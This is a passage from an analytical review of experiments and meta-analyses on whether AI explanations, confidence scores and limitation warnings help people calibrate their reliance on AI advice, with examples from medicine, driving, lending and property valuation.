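Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this, including delaying the advice and requiring people to answer before seeing it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

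In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on overreliance. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which students would drop out. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 students. Half the participants saw its advice immediately, while the other half had to answer first. Some in each half also saw an explanation.

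Those who answered first accepted more of the wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have accepted it 40% of the time would accept it about 51% of the time. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either half, but they did affect trust ratings, in a direction that depended on the order. On a five-point scale, people who answered first reported slightly higher trust with explanations than without (3.34 compared with 3.20), while the others reported slightly lower trust (3.09 compared with 3.25).

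The explanations could hardly have helped anyone find an error, because they listed the three facts about a student that best fitted the prediction, whether or not it was right. If a student was wrongly predicted to drop out, the explanation would list the three most worrying facts about that student. In the formula, s was again close to zero.

The reason answering first backfired is less clear. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the advice. The result may also depend on the details of the task, since everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, earned the same £3 however well they did, and learned their score only at the end. If the effect is general, it is a problem for research as well as for design, because nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, and that procedure might change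 how much people rely on the advice.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, and it can vary from case to case, as an error warning should. But it has to be well calibrated, meaning that when the AI gives 70% confidence, it is right in 70% of such cases.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess which city a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

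| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Ten points of error in either direction thus reduced the benefit by around 40%. Only about a quarter of the people given the inaccurate scores noticed that anything was wrong.

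In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and let them practise with feedback on every answer. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but their results did not improve significantly. People who learned that the AI was overconfident accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. They trusted both its confidence scores and its answers less, although the answers were as good as before.

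Correcting the confidence score therefore seems better than warning people about it. If a lender finds that its model was right in 70% of the past cases where it gave 80% confidence, the lender can show 70% in future cases like these.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage, and answered again. The suggestion was right in 10 puzzles. The confidence label was accurate in 8 puzzles, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was misleading in 7 and medium in the other 5.

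Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were accurate and by 2 when they were reversed. People who started with the wrong answer rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it when the labels were reversed, but accepted it more often when the labels were accurate. The two sets of puzzles were different and everyone saw them in the same order, which could explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

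Over the whole session, a high or low label correctly indicated whether the advice was right 8 times out of 15, hardly better than chance, but people kept following the labels. They may have done so because suggestions were hard to check and the label was the only clue that took no effort to use. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help, and guessing would have given 20%. Fregosi and colleagues think participants sensed which labels were misleading, since they rated advice with accurate labels as more useful. But that difference was small (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale), and the difference between high and low labels was much larger (2.48 compared with 1.87).

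### Warnings about a system's limits

A developer could instead tell people in advance what the system does badly, for example in a model card. In Ventura and colleagues' skin lesion study, one group saw before the task that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples. Everyone then rated the AI's predictions for 15 lesions.

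The warning had no lasting effect on general trust questionnaire scores once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups that existed before the task. It did affect ratings of individual predictions. The warned group and the group that saw no examples differed in how closely their case-by-case trust ratings matched the AI's real performance, but only on three of the six performance measures the researchers tried. Ventura and colleagues count this as partial support for their prediction that exposing limitations would calibrate trust best. Whether the examples were good or bad made no difference.

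The researchers also report that the set of lesions a person saw mattered far more than the warning. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the information given beforehand added about 3%. Part of the set's effect arose because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the same trust rating could be close to the AI's actual accuracy for one set and far from it for another. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

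Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants had little chance to learn, because they never found out which predictions were right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), by contrast, describes large randomised experiments in which both the accuracy that researchers stated for a model and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. But a single accuracy figure does not help people decide which advice to reject.

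### Results that do not fit

Fairly good evidence supports the idea that explanations help by making errors easy to detect. The main evidence comes from the mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues randomly varied the difficulty of checking, and the quiz results also support it. The lack of an effect in the medium mazes is evidence against a strict version of the idea, although the explanations may have saved too little effort there to change what people did.

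The claim that other explanations act as a sign of competence is less well supported. If it were generally true, explanations should have increased overreliance in the car and student experiments, where they gave people little help in finding errors. The increase in the car experiment was too small to distinguish from chance, and the student experiment showed no significant effect. In the Eurovision study, bogus explanations made people follow the AI less. A more careful claim is that explanations can raise trust when they look sensible and lower it when they look silly, without necessarily changing what people do. In the student experiment, the correlation between trust ratings and acceptance of the advice was only 0.25.

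The book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study is another exception. Highlights improved people's accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what happened with beer reviews. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were ones people seldom made, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think that people saw the AI fail on easy cases and relied on it less. If so, the errors were already easy to detect, and the feedback reduced overreliance, which the explanations were supposed to do.

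People who can easily spot a system's errors may still misjudge its overall accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated AI had marked human faces. It was easy to see when the AI had missed a face or marked something else, and the analysis included only people who had correctly judged at least 75% of its right answers and at least 75% of its errors. The AI was right 80% of the time in every round, but participants thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

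In two further experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, an AI sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced its answer. Its accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time people thought it was improving. The text and face tasks differed in too many ways to show that the highlighted words were responsible. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remembered the obvious mistakes with faces, whereas which words were important was partly a matter of opinion. A loan officer who catches a few glaring errors might similarly underrate a good scoring system and start overruling its correct refusals.

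## Experiments with doctors, drivers and other trained users

Most of the people in these experiments were amateurs at the task, while a loan officer or a doctor makes the same kind of decision every day. Training might protect experts from misplaced trust, because they may already know the right answer or recognise a bad explanation. But experts who are sure of their own judgment may ignore a system that is right. Researchers have studied this mostly in medicine.

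### Biased advice about chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They did two cases alone and six with advice from an AI. Three of those six used an ordinary model, and the other three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

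| Condition | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased advice misled clinicians mainly into diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. They could have noticed the problem from the heat maps, which, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told the medical magazine The Hospitalist that the team had meant these faults to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians relied on the advice anyway.

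Clinicians did about two points better on the biased cases with heat maps, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have helped a little, but they did not come close to undoing the harm.

This seems to conflict with the idea that explanations work when they make checking easy, since anyone can see at a glance that a heat map covers the bones instead of the lungs. But unlike a path that goes through a wall, such a map doesn't prove the advice wrong. An 80-year-old with thin bones may still have pneumonia. The clinician has to understand what the map means, conclude that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, and then diagnose the patient without the model's help. Clinicians more used to such maps might have done better.

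### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the opposite problem. They asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to judge whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant. For each lesion, the dermatologists set a slider, saw the AI's advice without an explanation, and could then move the slider. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time.

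Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 64% to 65%. If they had simply accepted all the advice, they would have scored 79%.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Changed to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

These dermatologists seldom changed their answers for any advice, so the 86% doesn't show that they were especially good at rejecting wrong advice. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI could have misled them, and gained one in only 10% of the cases where it could have helped. The scoring exaggerates the gap between these figures. Küper and colleagues counted the middle of the slider as wrong, so a small move could lose a right answer, while someone who was confidently wrong had to move the slider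 a long way to gain one.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed its advice less, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by about one point among those with more than five years of experience, about the same as among their junior colleagues.

Experts don't always hold back this much. The experienced quiz players in the tournament that Gor and colleagues studied missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, perhaps because many explanations cited clues they could check. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* also reports a larger gain, although the advice came without evidence. Physicians and medical students who looked at photographs of eardrums were right 64% of the time alone and 75% with invented AI advice, and accuracy rose at every level of experience. But the advice was right for 18 of the 21 images,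 so following it usually gave the right answer. Participants did worse on the other three images than on these 18 even before they saw the advice, and the gap widened afterwards.

### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

Heat maps may be a poor test of explanations, because doctors don't normally reason with them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

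Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used more familiar explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Their system named visual features that dermatologists learn to look for and marked them on the lesion. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it also gave the explanation. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. More experienced dermatologists benefited neither more nor less than others.

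The improvement was less than half an image out of the 16 each person judged. Everyone saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because doctors tend not to remember individual medical images. The dermatologists also agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second round (87% of cases, up from 86%), so some of the gain may come from following a fairly accurate system more often.

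It is also unclear whether the explanations were faithful, because the network had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the visual features and did not calculate the diagnosis from those features. The explanations may still have helped by pointing out something real on the skin.

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

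| Format of the advice | Gain over no help | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figures for the ranked list are for its first item. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

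Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list, which seems to have kept people from thinking of diagnoses that were not on it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better than those who saw only a diagnosis mainly because they accepted more correct diagnoses, and they accepted wrong ones about as often.

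GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. Flaws in the reasoning made little difference. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 91% when it was sound, perhaps because they recognised the diagnosis anyway.

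A doctor may also prefer explanations that do not help. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, by Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, compared four kinds of explanation in a clinical decision system. Users found two of the four easier to understand, but explanations could still lead them to rely too much on the system.

### Help that depends on the doctor's trust

The doctors in these studies got the same kind of help whether they trusted the AI or not. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the help from one case to the next. Doctors diagnosed artificial patients from lists of symptoms, and lay people answered school science questions. In each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, answered again, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

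Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Their general impression of the AI therefore influenced how they treated its advice on a particular patient, despite their medical training.

In further experiments, the program showed an argument for the AI's answer when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across both tasks, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final answers also became more accurate at those times. Doctors who saw a supporting argument with every diagnosis did worse than those who saw none.

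None of these explanations could be faithful, because the simulated AI had no reasons for its answers. A program picked them partly at random, and GPT-4o wrote a justification for whatever the program picked. The arguments contained no information about how the AI worked, and apparently helped by making people reconsider. When people saw a supporting argument, they also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which may explain some of the benefit.

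The approach would be hard to use in a hospital. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately enough from people's behaviour, so doctors would have to keep rating the system. It could also do harm if the AI were bad, because a doctor who rightly distrusted it would see persuasive arguments for its mistakes. The medical results come from only 20 doctors in each group, so they need repeating.

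### Validation instead of explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not rely on explanations to judge an AI's decision about one patient. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray mattered to the decision but not what the model detected there. The highlighted area might contain both a sign of pneumonia and the ordinary edge of a lung, and the doctor will tend to assume that the model used the sign of pneumonia. The explanation method also makes errors, so the doctor has reason to doubt the explanation as well as the decision.

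Ghassemi and colleagues recommend careful validation, which means testing how well the model performs on patients it has not seen, including patients from other hospitals. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, without fully understanding how. The researchers therefore warn regulators against making explanations a condition for using AI in health care.

One reply is that validation is weak evidence of how accurate a model is for unusual patients. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 people, 20 of whom have a rare lung disease. If the model is wrong about all 20, its overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. Even if it is right about all 20, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A doctor treating the next such patient would reasonably want to know what the model based its answer on.

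This is a gap in validation, but an explanation may not fill it. The doctor would have to recognise from the explanation that the model had gone wrong, and most of Jabbour's clinicians apparently did not, even when the model had relied on the bones. It might be more useful to warn the doctor that the test included only 20 similar patients.

Another reply is that explanations help developers find faults before anyone uses the system. *Mask of Truth* notes that models for medical images sometimes rely on irrelevant parts of the image that were correlated with a disease in the training data. Such models seem better than they are and do badly on images from elsewhere. Validation at a second hospital could reveal the drop in performance, and an explanation could help the developer find its cause.

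Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use, so the disagreement is mainly about what the doctor should see. A developer can compare thousands of heat maps, test a suspicion by altering the images, and discard maps that prove misleading, while a doctor has one patient and a few minutes. Jabbour also told The Hospitalist that researchers should focus on validation that identifies biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

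### Deciding what to hand over

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from experiments in which experts never saw the AI's advice on the cases they had to judge. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two such experiments. In the first, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of four flats. For each flat, they chose whether their own estimate or the AI's would count. The ten agents with the most accurate results each won €50.

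Half the agents had seen SHAP charts beforehand showing how the AI generally responded to features such as living space and year of construction. The charts did not explain the AI's answer for any of the four flats.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on flats they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
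| Average error on flats they handed over | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the asking price. The agents were very overconfident. The charts reduced the gap between the agents' expected and actual accuracy from 43 points to 29, but their actual accuracy did not change significantly.

The AI was much more accurate than the agents, so handing over more flats would have reduced the error even if the agents had chosen them at random. But if agents without charts had handed over 54% of their flats and their average errors had stayed the same, their overall error would still have been about €290,000. Agents with charts had an overall error of about €184,000, which suggests that they also made better choices about which flats to keep.

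The agents might instead have learned from the charts how to estimate prices. To check this, the researchers had them make some of their choices before seeing any details of the flat. The charts did not improve the agents' estimates for the flats they kept under these conditions, so the agents had probably become better at recognising which flats they would misjudge.

The charts also raised trust in the AI by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. This increase explained nearly a third of the rise in the number of flats handed over, but not the better choices.

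The second experiment tested 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, 152 of whom passed the attention checks. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans, and could again hand each case to an AI. Those who had seen charts of the AI's logic overestimated their own accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 11.8 for the others. They also handed over more of the loans (59.1% versus 53.5%), and the share of correct predictions was higher (66% versus 63.2%).

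Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that people in an earlier test had found hard, where a drop was warranted, and by 3.6 points on easy loans. The drop on easy loans was a mistake, because people had already been underconfident about them. Both drops occurred mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model gives great weight to a factor she has always ignored may start to doubt her judgment when that factor matters.

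*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that explanations can improve people's self-knowledge if they reveal a difference between human and machine reasoning, but that a merely fluent explanation can create an illusion of understanding. It cites an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

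Both experiments found this encouraging result in people who knew the field. But the participants learned about their own reliability, and the charts did not significantly change how accurate they thought the AI was. In the first experiment, handing every flat over to the AI would have reduced their average error further, to €113,524. If the AI had been biased, its charts might also have differed from the experts' reasoning, and the experts might have lost confidence in correct judgments. Neither experiment tested this.

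### Drivers

Drivers are also trained, but mostly to drive, whereas in an automated car they have to supervise. They must decide within seconds whether to take back control, so they have no time to study a list of the factors behind the car's decisions.

In a simulator experiment that Jeamin Koo and colleagues published in 2015, drivers heard a voice message just before the car braked automatically. Those who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about the experience. Designers relying on a questionnaire about how people felt would therefore have chosen a less safe design.

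The timing of an explanation can also affect trust. Na Du and colleagues reported in 2019 that 32 people in a simulator trusted an automated car more when they heard the explanation before the car acted than after. This doesn't show that the extra trust was justified, since people might have trusted the car just as much before a bad manoeuvre.

In a 2013 experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some drivers saw a display of how uncertain the car was about being able to continue. Compared with the other drivers, they trusted the car less, took control faster when they needed to, and spent more time looking at things other than the road.

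This is close to calibrated reliance, because drivers relaxed when the car could cope and responded when it could not. But they also come to depend on the display. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over 100 times and the display warns the driver in 95 of them. The driver may react faster in those 95 cases than someone without a display. A driver who has learned to look away until the display changes may react more slowly in the other five, and at high speed those five slow reactions could outweigh the 95 faster ones.

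Drivers may not notice that a display is unreliable, just as most people in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment did not notice that the confidence scores were inaccurate. Drivers also have less chance than those participants to compare confidence with outcomes, because nothing visible happens when the car's confidence score is too high on an empty road.

### Simulated cases and short sessions

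The people in these experiments knew that no patient would suffer and no car would crash. They might have been less careful than at work, or more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Doctors also lacked information they would normally have. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study saw photographs without the patient's history and could not ask whether a mole had changed.

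The mix of cases was also artificial, since half the lesions in that study were melanomas. With that mix, if a dermatologist using the system correctly identifies 83% of melanomas and 83% of harmless moles, 83% of the lesions she calls melanoma really are. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, she would find about 17 of them but also raise about 167 false alarms, so only 9% of her alarms would be right. A doctor who saw that many false alarms might begin to ignore the AI and its explanations.

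*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, so the results could not show whether the explanations were useful or merely persuasive.

Other experiments include far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, half the AI advice came from a biased model. A system in daily use might be right for weeks, and its users might gradually stop reading the explanations or lose the skill to question them. The estate agents finished their experiment in about 12 minutes, which is too short to show how carefully someone checks an AI's advice after several hundred correct answers in a row.

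## What pooled studies show

Experiments with explanations have found gains, losses and no difference, and many had too few participants to detect a small effect. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The main meta-analyses of explanations have pooled results on how many decisions people get right and how much they trust a system, but not on whether that trust is calibrated.

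Studies use different tasks and scales, so researchers convert the results to a common measure before pooling them. A standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they don't.

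### Correct decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone, with a standardised difference of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who received AI advice without explanations was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the first difference is about five points and the second is less than one. Most of the benefit comes from the advice, although the exact share is uncertain because the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of experiments.

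An earlier meta-analysis had reached nearly the same result with much less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used nine articles and estimated the added value of explanations at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a developer could not have predicted from the average whether adding explanations to a new system would help or do harm. In Haag's larger collection, most of the variation beyond chance came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the results were much more consistent and the average was 0.10.

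Haag also graded each experiment's risk of bias. Researchers commonly excluded participants after assigning them to groups, or did not describe how they had assigned them.

| Risk of bias | Explained advice compared with no help | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High | – | 0.28 |

In the second comparison, benefits were larger in the experiments at higher risk of bias. The estimate for low-risk experiments, 0.05, is not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall average falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero. Only four of the 33 experiments were at high risk, and their tasks may also have differed from the others', so bias may not explain the whole trend. But Haag let experiments count as low risk without a published analysis plan, so even 0.05 may be slightly too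 high.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. But the interval for counterfactuals, from −0.26 to 0.21, is too wide to show whether they work as well as the others. Haag suggests that whether an explanation suits the task matters more than what kind it is. A counterfactual might help someone explore how to change an outcome but be of little use for sorting cases quickly. This is compatible with the maze experiments, where a highlighted path helped more than a list of directions with the same content.

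Haag could not compare valid explanations with invalid ones because the experiments did not provide suitable data. The average therefore does not show whether valid explanations would do better.

### Levels of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2²) goes along with variation in explainability. At that correlation, about 56% of the systems in the more explainable half would also be in the more trusted half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in one place and weak in another, and "weak" seems more accurate.

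The correlation also concerns how much people trust a system, not whether that trust is justified. Suppose people rate their trust in each output from 0 to 10, and explanations raise every rating by one point. Trust and explainability would then be positively correlated, although people would trust wrong outputs more too. Now suppose explanations raise the ratings of right outputs by one point and lower those of wrong outputs by one point. If half the outputs are wrong, average trust stays the same and the correlation is zero, although trust is better calibrated. A stronger correlation would therefore not necessarily have meant better-calibrated trust. Atf and Lewis want developers to aim for systems that deserve lasting trust instead of concentrating on immediate trust.

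Several systematic reviews found mixed results but did not pool the data. Visser (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, called the evidence on explanations and trust mixed or inconclusive. Of the ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, five found that explanations increased trust, two found both increases and decreases, two found no difference, and one was inconclusive. In the 20 papers on explanations in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, heat maps sometimes increased trust and reliance in complex visual tasks. In other cases, explanations left trust unchanged, slowed people down, or required more mental effort, especially when people saw several kinds at once.

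Reviews that count studies in this way give a small experiment as much weight as a large one, so they can't establish how big an effect is. But they can cover outcomes that researchers rarely measure in the same way. Raees and Papangelis looked at what improved appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Making people think before they accepted advice tended to help, as did second opinions. Explanations that listed the important inputs or showed similar examples had no clear effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

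### Teams and their better member

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues applied a stricter standard, comparing a person working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 90%, and the two together 80%, the person gains ten points from the AI's help, but the pair does ten points worse than the AI alone. Researchers call it synergy when the pair does better than either would alone.

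On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. These pairs tended to outperform both members when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores led pairs to outperform their better member.

Negative synergy can occur even when users can recognise bad advice and their reliance on the AI is fairly well calibrated. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its user rejects five of the ten wrong outputs and six of the 90 right ones. The user rejects a much larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones (50% against about 7%), but the pair gets only 89 cases right, one fewer than the AI alone. To beat a very accurate AI, a user must rarely overrule it when it is right.

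### Five assumptions

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, draw a much more negative conclusion about the field. Their team of more than 40 researchers includes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who argued in 2021 that doctors should rely on validation instead of explanations. They criticise post-hoc explanations meant for a system's users, but not interpretable models or tools that developers use to find bugs. They judge these explanations by whether they calibrate users' trust, which was the goal of a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2016.

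In their view, the field rests on five false assumptions:

- people always need, or benefit from, explanations of an algorithm in order to trust it;
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people;
- people and AI systems form knowledge largely by computation;
- AI can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts;
- explanations calibrate trust.

Against the fifth, Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 recommended protocols for brain scans, and its detailed, fluent explanations made people more likely to defer to it even when it was wrong.

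They also make a logical argument about explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model is complete and faithful, the original was not really a black box and needed no separate explanation, a point close to Rudin's. If the second model is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to the black box is itself unclear, and explaining that relation would require a third model, then a fourth, without end.

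The claim about an endless series of explanations is weaker, because people can use an incomplete explanation without having another one to explain it. A regulator who reruns a lender's model to check its stated reason tests the part of the explanation that the applicant needs, even though the explanation remains incomplete.

The pooled results support only part of the critique. A correlation of 0.2 and an accuracy gain of 0.05 to 0.09 are poor results for a field that promised calibrated trust, and they are strong evidence against assuming that explanations always help. But explanations did not make decisions worse on average. They also did not cause the harm in one of the critique's examples. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased AI with explanations, but accuracy fell at least as much without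 the explanations.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify what a system does instead of explaining it to users. Like Ghassemi in an earlier paper, they compare this to testing medicines. Certification could keep a bad model from reaching users. But a loan officer could learn from a certificate only how often a model is right, and would still have to decide whether to believe it about a particular applicant. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend prompts that make users consider why a recommendation might be wrong, which would help with that decision if users could find the answer.

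### Feedback on results

The averages may be disappointing partly because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed Vaccaro's 74 studies with this in mind. They do not discuss Afroogh's paper, but their results address its fifth assumption. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies included feedback on results. A separate survey by Vivian Lai and colleagues found feedback in six of 124 studies.

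Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without feedback. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, so each has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Results included | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

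When people saw explanations but got no feedback, person and system together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair tended to do better than either alone, though the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with right answers and which with wrong ones. For example, a loan officer who learned the outcome of each case might notice that refusals based mainly on a recent move were often mistaken.

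This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The lower-left figure is based on 24 results, against 148 for the lower-right one, and only four of the ten studies with feedback tested explanations at all. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. They still describe their results as correlational.

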